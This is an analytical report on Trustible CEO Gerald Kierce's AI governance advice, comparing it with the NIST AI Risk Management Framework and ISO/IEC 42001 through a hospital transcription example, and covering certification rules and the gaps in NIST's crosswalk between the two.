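# Gerald Kierce on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as foundations for company AI governance

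## Who Gerald Kierce is and what part Trustible plays at NIST

Gerald Kierce is co-founder and chief executive of Trustible, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that sells software for running AI governance programmes. These are the roles, rules, reviews and records an organisation uses to decide which uses of AI to allow and how to oversee them. A hospital's programme might include keeping a list of the AI tools its staff use, making a named person responsible for each, and reviewing a tool that drafts patient notes before any doctor relies on it.

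Companies building an AI governance programme can draw on published guidance, and some must also obey AI laws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on managing AI risks (NIST, *About The AI RMF*, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, processes and reviews an organisation uses to direct its handling of AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against it, and BSI's *Shaping trust in AI* describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that sets common rules for AI across the European Union (Chaudhary, *How Can ISO/IEC 42001 & NIST AI RMF Help Comply*, 2025).

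The AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act differ in what happens to a company that falls short. A company that ignores the AI RMF breaks no rule, since NIST is a standards agency and does not regulate companies. The framework also has no certificate, as *Artificial Intelligence Frameworks and Regulations* (Jones, 2026) notes in comparing it with the ISO standard, so a company that advertises its alignment with NIST is reporting its own judgement. A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not get a certificate and may lose a customer who wanted one, while a company that violates the EU AI Act breaks the law.

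### From FiscalNote to Trustible

Kierce came to AI from the business side. He grew up in Puerto Rico, earned degrees in entrepreneurship and political science at the University of Dayton, and worked at the Corporate Executive Board, an advisory firm now part of the research company Gartner. He then spent nearly a decade at FiscalNote, which sells information about policy and markets, according to his biography in AI Data Analytics Network's *Gerald Kierce*. His jobs there included customer success, product marketing and chief of staff, and he eventually led the company's AI Solutions division as vice president and general manager.

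His co-founder, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, also came from FiscalNote and is a machine-learning engineer by background. Trustible (2023) announced its launch on 19 April 2023, three months after NIST published the AI RMF, with $1.6 million from investors led by Harlem Capital. Two years later, Trustible (2025) raised another $4.6 million. Lookout Ventures led that round, and the Office of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took part. The company said 38% of its customers were in the Fortune 500.

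In CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview with the Coalition for Health AI, Kierce calls Trustible's product "TurboTax for AI governance", after the American tax-filing software. A customer enters a proposed use case, meaning a particular use of an AI system, with its purpose, its users and the people it affects. The software scores the risk based on the use case's attributes, recommends next steps and routes the proposal through reviews and approvals. It also maps the customer's work to more than ten sets of rules and guidance, including the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, according to the product description in Gartner's *Trustible Responsible AI Governance* (2026).

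This gives Kierce a commercial interest in the spread of governance standards. A firm with three AI tools and no outside standard to meet can manage with a spreadsheet, but one with hundreds of tools and several overlapping frameworks has a record-keeping problem, which Trustible sells software to solve. The interest sometimes shows in the company's language. At its launch, Trustible distinguished standards from regulations, offering to help customers "adopt" the former, such as the AI RMF, and "comply with" the latter, such as the EU AI Act. In October 2025, the announcement of its partnership with the AI insurer Armilla AI gave both the Act and the AI RMF as examples of "legal and regulatory obligations" (Trustible and Armilla AI, 2025). For most companies the AI RMF is not a legal or regulatory obligation, so a buyer who took the phrase at face value would overestimate how urgently they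 need the software.

Kierce himself has said very little about the two standards by name. He mentions neither in his written interviews of March 2024 and March 2026, though in the later one he refers generally to "evolving standards, regulations, and frameworks". He also mentions neither in the remarks that Trustible attributed to him in its 2023 and 2025 announcements. The summary of the Tesoro AI Podcast's *AI Governance and Responsible Innovation* (2024) mentions the EU AI Act but neither standard. Neither appears in the summary on Podchaser of another podcast conversation with him, or in the abstract of the talk he was due to give in June 2026 with Sophia Toomey, who manages AI governance at the defence contractor Leidos. He may well have discussed either standard aloud, since these are summaries rather than transcripts.

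The names appear instead in the company's material. Trustible's first newsletter, signed by the team, offered readers a cheat sheet comparing the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. *Trustible* (2026), an entry in a software directory, records that all three names appeared on the company's website on 12 September 2026. A chief executive presumably agrees with what his company publishes, but a product that maps to a standard is weak evidence of what he thinks the standard is good for.

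### Three reasons for governance

Kierce made his general case for governance in *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), a March interview with the RAI Institute, a non-profit whose members included Trustible. He said organisations should make governance a priority because it is good business and leads to better AI products, because regulation will require it, and because it is the right thing to do.

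To make the business case for governance, Kierce cited a then-recent Gartner report in which 46% of organisations with AI governance frameworks had seen revenue rise and 30% had seen costs fall. He concluded that governance, done correctly, can speed up AI adoption.

The figures are now old, and even in 2024 they could not support that conclusion because they describe only organisations that had adopted governance. Revenue rises at many companies in an ordinary year, so 46% means little without the same figure for companies that had no framework, which Kierce did not give. Even a difference between the two groups would not show that governance caused it. Companies that are already growing can better afford a governance team, and a well-run company may be good at both governance and sales for unrelated reasons. The percentages also don't show how large the gains were.

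Later versions of the claim have the same weakness. In 2025 Trustible reported that one Fortune 500 customer, a consumer goods maker, had doubled its number of AI use cases since adopting the software. That may be true, and Trustible may have contributed, but AI was spreading quickly anyway. Chaudhary puts the share of organisations using generative AI at 33% in 2023 and 65% in 2024. In March 2026 Kierce told CHAI that organisations with structured governance "often dramatically increase" the number of use cases they can deploy, but he offered no figures. The mechanism he has in mind is plausible, since a clear route to approval should get a good proposal into use faster than a series of improvised meetings. Testing it would require comparing similar companies that adopted governance at different times, or at least recording how long proposals waited before and after.

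Kierce's argument from regulation is that the EU AI Act was "around the corner" in March 2024, its requirements would take time to put in place, and companies that waited would pay more to add compliance to systems already running. This argument is stronger than the one from revenue because it doesn't depend on a survey. But it does require the early work to match what the law eventually demands, since a company that builds the wrong records will have to pay to redo them.

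Kierce gave the ethical reason in a single sentence, without an argument, but a later answer in the same interview explains it further. He said he had spoken to hundreds of companies and that most people in them meant well. In his view, they did not want to deploy a discriminatory system but lacked the tools and skills to foresee and prevent the harm. If he is right, software and training are sensible remedies, and Trustible sells the software. Better tools will not dissuade any company that cuts corners for profit, so regulators and courts would have to deal with such companies.

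### The NIST AI Consortium

Trustible's formal tie to NIST is its membership of what is now the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency on AI. NIST (2023) called for members on 2 November 2023, a day after the US government announced a new AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. The consortium was to be a core part of that institute. NIST wanted companies, universities and civil society groups to use the consortium to share information, do joint research and help assess test systems, and so improve the measurement of AI.

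Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the standard contract between a US federal laboratory and outside collaborators. NIST expected them to contribute expertise, in areas ranging from AI measurement to economic analysis, along with models, data or products that could demonstrate "pathways" to trustworthy AI through the AI RMF. It also asked for infrastructure for joint projects and space to host researchers and workshops. A company of Trustible's size is more likely to contribute expertise and a product.

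NIST launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members. The planned work included guidelines for risk management, evaluating what AI systems can do, and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). Trustible was on NIST's first membership list, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

The consortium was originally called the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its host institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. On 29 May 2026 NIST gave the consortium its present name, widened its purpose to include AI innovation and adoption, and called for new members. The consortium now has six task groups. One writes templates for documenting datasets, models and AI systems, which is close to Trustible's business. Another prepares early drafts of testing standards for private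 standards bodies to develop.

Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Trustible is still on the membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, so it presumably signed. Several founding members, including Accenture, Databricks, Hugging Face and the Responsible AI Institute itself, are no longer listed. Trustible therefore appears to have chosen to keep its membership from 2024. It is harder to tell what the company has done as a member, because the list does not describe members' contributions.

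*Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* (Bedford, 2025), the local development agency's news story on the 2025 funding round, accurately counts the consortium among Trustible's "network of collaborators". But NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, as the University of Southern California noted when it described its own membership. Membership also does not set Trustible apart from its rivals, because Credo AI and Holistic AI, which sell competing governance software, are on the October 2026 list as well.

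Consortium membership also does not make Trustible an author of the AI RMF. NIST published the framework before Trustible's public launch and about nine months before inviting anyone to join the consortium. Trustible could have contributed to the Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 companion document that applies the framework to generative AI. NIST invited comments on a draft that April, and its list of commenters includes Credo AI, OpenAI, Microsoft and dozens of others, but not Trustible. The company may still have contributed through the consortium's meetings or through a trade association that wrote on behalf of its members.

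## How Kierce's steps compare with the NIST framework

Kierce's advice on building an AI governance programme has four steps. The working part of the AI RMF, which NIST calls the Core, describes 72 outcomes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups them into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The functions contain 19 categories in total, and each category contains subcategories that describe one outcome each. The numbering follows this structure, so Govern 1.6 is the sixth subcategory in Govern's first category.

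### The four functions

Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, staff training and suppliers. Under Govern 1.6, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and under Govern 2.3, "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from AI. These arrangements support the other three functions, which a company mostly carries out separately for each AI system.

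In Map, a company works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. It also plans how people will supervise the system. Map 3.5 reads in part, "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". By the end, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

The Measure function covers testing before launch and regularly afterwards. Measure 2.3 calls for performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", so a vendor's results from a quiet laboratory would not be enough for a noisy clinic. Under Measure 1.1, a company also writes down the risks it will not or cannot measure, because someone reading the test report could otherwise mistake a missing result for a good one.

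In the Manage function, the company decides what to do about an AI system and its risks. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether the system "achieves its intended purposes" and whether the project should proceed. It can reduce, transfer (to an insurer, for instance), avoid or accept each serious risk. Manage 2.4 covers switching off a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use.

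NIST writes that the Core's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a set order, because organisations differ in needs and resources. A small firm may pick the subcategories that suit it, while a large one may apply them all. Once a company has its governance in place, it can take the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map and to return to earlier work as circumstances change. For example, if a hospital approves a transcription tool for staff meetings and doctors then start using it with patients, the hospital needs to map the tool again.

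This flexibility lets almost anyone use the framework. It also means two companies can both say they follow the AI RMF after doing very different amounts of work.

### Kierce's order of work

Kierce advises companies to start with an inventory of their AI, give each entry a named owner, agree on a way to classify risk, and then collect evidence from normal operations. He does not tie these steps to the AI RMF, so the pairings that follow are this report's comparison of his advice with NIST's wording.

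Kierce's inventory step closely matches Govern 1.6, except that NIST refers to an inventory of AI systems, while Kierce usually talks about use cases. A hospital that uses one transcription tool in staff meetings and in consultations has one system and two use cases. If its inventory lists the tool only once, a reviewer could easily miss the second use.

Naming an owner corresponds to Govern 2.1, under which a company documents who is responsible for what and makes this clear to its staff. The wider category, Govern 2, adds that these people should have the training and authority to do the job. An owner without the authority to pause a faulty tool can do little more than report it.

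A shared risk classification draws on three of the NIST framework's functions. Under Govern 1.3 a company decides how much risk management different situations need, under Map 5.1 it estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, and under Manage 1.2 it decides which risks to treat first. Kierce told CHAI that such a system is useful because a hospital group may have hundreds or thousands of use cases and only a handful of people to review them. Those reviewers cannot study every proposal closely. The classification also has to mean the same thing across departments, since a privacy officer and an engineer may both call a tool "high risk" for unrelated reasons. Kierce noted that expertise is uneven across organisations and that committees drawn from several teams help build a common understanding.

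Evidence from normal operations might include approval records, users' corrections to a tool's output, and failure reports. This evidence fits Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring systems in use, and Manage 4.1, which covers plans for gathering user feedback and handling incidents after launch. Records that staff create as they work are also more convincing than a file assembled just before an audit.

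But companies can only collect operating evidence once people have started using the tool. The biggest gap between the four steps and the framework is that NIST also calls for testing before launch. Kierce doesn't object to checks before launch, since Trustible's software routes proposals through reviews and approvals. But a review of a proposal can miss faults that only appear when someone runs the tool on realistic material.

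Kierce also has a 90-day plan for starting a programme. Three months is a reasonable time to list a company's tools and find owners for them, but it is short for gathering evidence, because a tool that goes live in the third month will have produced only a few weeks of records by day 90. NIST sets no such deadline and expects work on all four functions to continue as long as a system is in use.

His co-founder, Gamino-Cheong, told CHAI that many companies already have privacy and security protections but do not count them as ways of reducing AI risk. When Trustible helps a customer match these protections to its list of perceived risks, he said, twenty risks may shrink to two or three that need attention. This exercise fits under Map 4.2 of the AI RMF, which calls for a company to identify its existing controls. Measure 1.2 then adds regular checks on whether the controls work. A company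 that stopped after the matching could dismiss a risk too early. For example, encryption may keep a thief from reading a patient's notes, but it won't stop an AI tool from writing the wrong drug in them.

### One transcription tool, two uses

Kierce told CHAI that governance is less about models than many people assume, because "risk often depends more on the use case than the model". As an example, he contrasted recording an internal call with recording a patient's appointment with a doctor. He did not develop the example further, but NIST's four functions can be used to do so. Suppose a hospital uses the same AI model to transcribe and summarize both kinds of conversation.

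Under Govern, the hospital would enter the two uses separately in its inventory. An office manager could own the first, but the second would need an owner with clinical authority. The hospital may need people's consent for either recording, but only the one of the consultation is certain to contain a patient's health information. Training would differ too. Kierce pointed out that the enthusiasts who first try an AI tool usually know how to supervise it, but that the wider staff who adopt it later may not. A doctor needs to know which kinds of mistake to look for and when to override the tool.

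The difference in risk becomes clear under Map. Suppose the model sometimes transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". After an internal call, someone might order fifty chairs, and a colleague who was on the call would probably notice. In a consultation, the number could be a dose in milligrams. Another doctor might read the note months later with no memory of the conversation to check it against, and the patient may never see the note. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Even if the error is equally likely in both settings, the possible harm is much greater in the clinic.

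The probability is likely to differ too, because consultations are full of drug names and patients may be in pain or speaking a second language. Under Measure, the hospital would therefore need to test the tool on realistic consultations and check whether it performs worse for some groups of patients. The hospital should count a wrong dose separately from a misspelt name, since an overall accuracy score would hide the difference. For internal calls, a few staff could compare some summaries with what they remember.

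Under Manage, the hospital might accept the remaining risk for internal calls and label each summary as an AI draft. For consultations, it could require the doctor to correct and sign every note before it enters the patient's record. The hospital would also need a way for patients to report mistakes and a plan for returning to typed notes if the tool fails.

Even "internal call" may be too broad a category. An employer could use the same tool for a call about the canteen and a call about planned redundancies, but a leak of the second could do real damage. Kierce's point that small differences between use cases can change the risk dramatically applies here.

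The example supports part of his claim. The hospital has good reason to treat the two uses differently even though the model is the same, so approving a model once for every purpose would be a mistake. But because the example involves only one model, it can't show that the use matters *more* than the model. The hospital would also have to compare different models in the same use. If one model invented a sentence in every tenth consultation and another in every ten-thousandth, the choice of model would matter a great deal. Kierce's claim allows for such cases because he says "often".

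Some risks also begin with the model and affect every use at once. Gamino-Cheong gave an example in the same interview, saying that companies often learn little about what changed between versions of a model and so have to make their own assessments. If a supplier's update makes the model worse at recognising spoken numbers, the tool gets worse in both the boardroom and the clinic. The owners of individual use cases might each see a few odd errors without realising that the errors share a cause.

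In the AI RMF, NIST warns that a developer may not reveal how it measured risk, and that its measures may not suit the company using the system. Manage 3.2 covers the continued monitoring of pre-trained models that a company builds on. A hospital therefore needs to track its use cases and the models behind them. When a model changes, the hospital can look up every affected use and retest the model's use in consultations before its use in internal calls. Kierce's emphasis on the use case helps the hospital decide what to retest first, but the hospital needs the record of models to know that a retest is due.

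### What the Generative AI Profile adds

Despite its main title, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is not a new edition of the AI RMF. It is the Generative AI Profile, the companion document on AI that produces text, images, audio and other content. NIST identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Five of them concern harmful material or misuse:

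- information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- threats to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation
- threats to information security, such as easier hacking

Three more are data privacy, intellectual property and environmental impacts. The other four are confabulation, harmful bias or homogenisation (outputs that are too alike), human-AI configuration (how people and AI systems work together), and value chain and component integration (parts from outside suppliers).

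The Profile also suggests actions, each with a code that ties it to a subcategory. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under Govern 1.3, and NIST tags it with the risks it addresses, including confabulation. A company that has organised its work by subcategory can therefore add the new actions to its existing records. Some actions are for developers and others are for organisations that use a finished product, so not every action suits every company. NIST also covered only some of the subcategories because it concentrated on governance, testing before launch, the disclosure of incidents and content provenance (where a piece of content came from).

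The most useful addition for the hospital is the treatment of confabulation, NIST's term for false output that a system presents confidently, which most people call hallucination. NIST includes output that departs from the material the system received, which is the danger in a summary. A misheard number is at least based on something the patient said, but a confabulating model might write that the patient reported no chest pain when nobody had mentioned the subject. The Profile gives the example of a false summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

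NIST's account of human-AI configuration also gives reason to doubt the hospital's main safeguard, the doctor's signature. People can defer too much to automated systems, which is called automation bias, and NIST notes that they may rely on generative AI too heavily as it becomes more reliable. A doctor who has signed two hundred accurate notes may only skim the next one. The hospital could test for this by putting known errors into practice notes and counting how many the doctors catch. If the doctors miss most of the errors, their signatures do little to protect patients, though they still record who is responsible.

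Several suggested actions help with the problem of changing models. In GV-1.6-003, NIST recommends that companies consider recording the underlying model and its version in their inventories, along with known faults and the people responsible for oversight. Other suggested actions include contract terms that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes, and checks of suppliers against public databases of AI incidents. NIST also warns that a model can become a single point of failure when many products depend on it. This strengthens the case for tracking models, because a hospital could buy transcription and triage tools from two companies and find that both use the same model.

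### No acceptable error rate

The hospital still has to decide how many false notes are too many. GV-1.3-002 recommends that a company set minimum performance thresholds and use them when deciding whether to launch, but it does not specify the numbers. NIST says the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is prepared to bear. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST expects organisations to define a reasonable level themselves.

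One hospital could therefore accept a hundred times as many serious errors in patients' notes as another, such as one in every thousand notes rather than one in every hundred thousand. Both could document their choice, test against it and truthfully say that they had followed the framework.

NIST had good reason to leave out a numerical limit. It wrote the AI RMF for every industry, and a limit strict enough for medical notes would be too strict for the minutes of a routine meeting. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop safely where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as severe harm that is already happening. That would help in an obvious disaster, but not much with a tool that makes a serious mistake once in several thousand notes.

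Kierce told CHAI that the science of measuring risk is still developing in some areas, such as "how much hallucination is acceptable in a medical context", and he does not claim to have that number. He advised weighing benefits against harms, as people do in bioethics, and remembering that AI may sometimes be less risky than the human alternative. This is a sensible way to start, since doctors also make mistakes in their notes. The hospital could have reviewers compare AI notes and typed notes with recordings of the same consultations.

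Even then the result might be hard to interpret. NIST notes that AI systems perform tasks differently from people, which makes a human baseline difficult to establish. For instance, doctors may leave out more details, while the AI tool may invent more. The hospital would have to decide for itself how many omissions are as bad as one invention, which is a medical and ethical judgement, though software like Trustible's can record the decision and remind people to review it.

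### The unfinished revision

The current AI RMF is still version 1.0, though the US government has ordered changes. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from it. The instruction is in the plan's section on protecting free speech and "American values" in AI.

The order applies more clearly to some parts of the text than to others. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. The Generative AI Profile, a separate document, discusses it at some length. The clearest target in the Core is Govern 3, which gives priority to "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of AI, could also change, although it does not use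 the words "climate change". The order does not name Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias. Even if that measure changed, the hospital would still need to know whether its transcription tool fails patients with certain accents, because those patients would otherwise get worse notes.

In June 2026, NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version 1.0 as under revision. In late August, the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. These pages contradict some websites that describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as already published. NIST has since retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page, last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

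NIST has also begun to extend the framework while revising it. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure. A company starting now has little reason to wait for the revision, since an inventory and a list of owners will be useful whatever the new version contains. But it should note which version its records refer to, because controls labelled "Govern 3.1" may need new labels if NIST removes or renumbers that subcategory.

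## What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

A company can follow as much or as little of the AI RMF as it likes, but to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 and show an outside auditor that it has done so. The requirements cover how the company manages AI but don't limit how often an AI system may be wrong.

### From scope to improvement

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. It shares its clause numbers and much of its general wording with other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A hospital already certified to one of those standards can extend its existing audits and document controls to AI.

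Clause 4 requires the hospital to determine what its AI systems are for and what its own role is. It is a customer for a transcription tool it buys and a producer of any model it builds. The hospital must identify who has a stake in its use of AI, such as patients and regulators, and record which activities the management system covers. A note to this clause refers readers to the AI RMF for more on roles. Clause 4 also requires every company to decide whether climate change is relevant. The White House wants NIST to remove that subject from its framework.

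Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, supply the resources and give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard. Clause 6 covers planning, including how to handle risk, and clause 7 covers support, such as training and records. The hospital would need evidence that the doctors who check AI notes are competent to do so.

Clause 8 requires the hospital to carry out its plans by running its controls, monitoring whether they work, managing changes and keeping control of relevant products from suppliers. Clause 9 calls for measurement, internal audits and reviews by top management. Under clause 10, a company that finds a failure must correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, so if cardiologists are signing notes without reading them, retraining those cardiologists isn't enough.

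### Impact, risk and treatment

Clause 6 contains three processes that are easy to confuse. In an *AI system impact assessment*, the hospital considers how the transcription tool could affect individuals, groups and society, when staff use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. The hospital might find that patients with certain accents get worse notes, or that doctors will use the tool in languages nobody has tested.

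An *AI risk assessment* starts from the hospital's objectives for AI. The hospital identifies what could help or hinder them, estimates the consequences and, where it can, the likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. The risk assessment must take the impact assessment's findings into account, so it includes the harm to patients with accents as well as risks that fall mainly on the hospital, such as a supplier going out of business.

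The separate impact assessment matters because a company can meet its objectives and still hurt people. A hospital could reach its target of 99% accuracy across all notes while the tool fails badly for a small group of patients. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, have since published a standard for these assessments, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which includes a template and an annex on using it alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

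*AI risk treatment* means deciding what to do about the risks. The hospital chooses its controls and compares them with the list in Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including some controls and excluding others. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. The statement of applicability gives an auditor specific commitments to check, and the AI RMF has no equivalent.

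Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups, covering topics from data quality to suppliers. A company does not have to use them all. A hospital that only buys AI could reasonably leave out the control on documenting a system's design and development. It would have more trouble justifying the omission of control A.8.3, which would give patients a way to report harm.

Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control, and companies do not have to justify departing from it. Some of it suits the transcription tool well. Under B.6.2.4, a company's test plan can include acceptable error rates, which the company chooses itself. The text mentions background noise in speech recognition as a factor that might explain a missed target. B.6.2.6 suggests consulting experts and considering how existing non-AI methods perform, which is close to Kierce's advice to compare AI with the human alternative.

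### What an auditor certifies

A company seeking a certificate hires a certification body. That body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules specific to AI and was published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, examines certification bodies using a checklist that reproduces rules from both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

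The certifier may not sell the client advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The people who carried out the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. Each auditor must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. Lead auditors would normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025 they may count three information-security audits instead. A company that is choosing a certifier now has good reason to ask how much experience the audit team has with AI.

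The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the management system works and whether the company follows its own policies. They look at samples and must include a disclaimer about this in their report.

Auditors also determine whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its management system, so the audit checks more than paperwork. But this can count against a company that sets stricter objectives. Suppose one hospital aims for no more than one serious error in every thousand notes and meets its target, while another aims for one in a hundred thousand and narrowly misses. The second hospital's notes are far safer, but its auditor has to report a missed objective.

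The company proposes the scope of the certificate, and the certifier must ensure that this scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A management system can cover just part of an organisation, so a hospital group might certify only one site. The certificate must state its scope and the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. A customer should read both before assuming that the certificate applies to the product on offer.

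Certification runs on a three-year cycle. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which may cover only part of the system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit in the third year. They can also visit at short notice after a complaint or a change. Some certifiers issue one-year certificates, partly to make sure the client pays for the next audit. This does not conform to the rules, according to European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026).

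None of this certifies that an AI product is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, and it bars a company from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. The maker of a transcription tool could run a well-organised management system and still sell a tool whose transcripts include made-up symptoms. ISO notes that a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers the certification of AI products.

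A certificate also doesn't show that a company's AI has caused less harm than it otherwise would have. To test that, researchers would need to track error or incident rates at certified companies and similar uncertified ones, starting before the certified companies sought certification. Without that comparison, the results would have the same weakness as Kierce's revenue figures. The rules for AI certifiers are also too new for a long follow-up. A company first certified after July 2025 can't complete a three-year certification cycle before July 2028.

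### "Say It, Do It, Prove It"

Kierce has a short formula for governance, "Say It, Do It, Prove It". A company states its rules, follows them and keeps evidence that it did. He also wants the evidence to arise from normal operations. The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 is not his, but the fit is close:

| Kierce's phrase | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the hospital might show |
|---|---|---|
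| Say It | AI policy (5.2), objectives (6.2), statement of applicability (6.1.3) | A rule that a doctor checks every AI note |
| Do It | Operational control (8.1), risk treatment (8.3) | Doctors correcting notes before they enter the record |
| Prove It | Records (7.5), monitoring (9.1), internal audit (9.2) | Dated corrections, and test results for the doctors' checks |

The audit follows much the same order. Stage 1 mostly covers what the company has said, and stage 2 covers what it does and can prove.

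Kierce is stricter than the standard about where evidence comes from. Clause 8.1 requires enough documentation to give confidence that processes ran as planned, but the records don't have to be a by-product of daily work, so staff could fill in some of them the week before an audit. Control A.6.2.8 comes closer to Kierce's position because it calls for event logs at least while an AI system is in use. A log of when each doctor opened, edited and signed a note is harder to alter afterwards than a form with a box marked "reviewed".

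The formula also lets a company promise very little, keep the promise and prove that it did. ISO/IEC 42001 offers some protection against this, since the company must assess harm to people outside it, justify the controls it leaves out and keep improving the system. But a company can meet all these requirements with a weak rule, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the rule is good enough.

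### What the crosswalk can and cannot show

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that pairs provisions of the AI RMF with related provisions of ISO/IEC 42001. Each of the 72 AI RMF subcategories is paired with at least one ISO provision, but the individual rows don't support the conclusion that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has already done everything in NIST's framework.

NIST pairs Govern 1.6, on having an inventory of AI systems, for example, with sections B.4.2 to B.4.6 of the ISO guidance. Those sections cover documenting the resources an AI system depends on, which are its components, data, tools, computing equipment and people. An inventory lists the AI systems the hospital has, while resource documentation records what each one needs. The hospital could document its transcription tool thoroughly without knowing that the emergency department had started using an AI triage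 tool, or have a complete list of product names without knowing where any of the products got their data.

Other parts of ISO/IEC 42001 give a company reason to keep an inventory. Clause 4.1 requires it to consider the purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and a note to clause 6.1.1 calls for it to determine opportunities and uses for each system or group of systems. This is hard to do without a list, but no clause clearly requires one, and the list would only have to cover systems within the management system's scope. A company using both documents should therefore keep the organisation-wide inventory that Kierce puts first and link each entry to its resource file.

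Some pairings are much closer. Govern 2.1, on documented roles, and clause 5.3, on assigning and communicating responsibilities, call for nearly the same work. Other pairings are looser than the one for Govern 1.6. NIST pairs Govern 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, only with the guidance on operation and monitoring, which covers repairs, updates and support but not retirement. Measure 2.11, which calls for a company to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, is paired with ISO guidance on impact assessment, where fairness is one of several areas to consider. A hospital could discuss accents in its impact assessment without ever measuring the tool's errors for patients with accents.

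The table also omits clause 8.1 of the ISO standard, which includes the duties to monitor whether controls work and to review unintended changes. A company that relied only on the crosswalk to move from the AI RMF to the ISO standard could miss one of the standard's most important clauses.

NIST also worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published edition, and some labels in the crosswalk conflict. B.2.2 is "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, but "Customers" is B.10.4 in the published standard. The crosswalk is useful for finding passages to compare, but before reusing a record, a company should read both provisions in full and check whether the record would satisfy both.

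### "Year Two" and the calendar

Kierce argues in his discussion of "Year Two" that oversight must respond to changes in AI systems and not to the calendar. The tests a company used to approve a tool in its first year may no longer describe that tool. If auditors visit the hospital in March and the supplier replaces the transcription model in April, a yearly audit could leave the change unexamined for many months. The hospital must tell its certifier promptly about major changes to its management system, but a new model version may not count as one.

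External audits alone don't meet Kierce's demand, but the standard also requires the company to act between audits. Under clause 8.2, the company must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur. Clause 8.1 requires it to review the consequences of unintended changes, and clause 10.1 requires continual improvement. The guidance in Annex B also covers drift, where a system's performance changes because its input data has changed, even though nobody has altered the model.

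This is a good reply to Kierce's objection, though the wording allows for delay. The standard does not define a "significant" change, so a hospital could treat the April update as routine. The rule for impact assessments is also narrower than the one for risk assessments, because Clause 8.4 mentions proposed changes but not changes that have already occurred. Under a literal reading, an unannounced update could require a new risk assessment but no new impact assessment until the next scheduled date. The hospital can close this gap by requiring a check of both assessments for every new model version.

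AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem harder. Locke (2026), of Swinburne Law School, argues that point-in-time audits based on documents cannot keep pace with agents that write their own code and may exist only briefly. An agent could start, act and shut down between two internal audits. A company using such agents would need automatic logs and limits that apply while the agents are running, and audits that check that those limits work.

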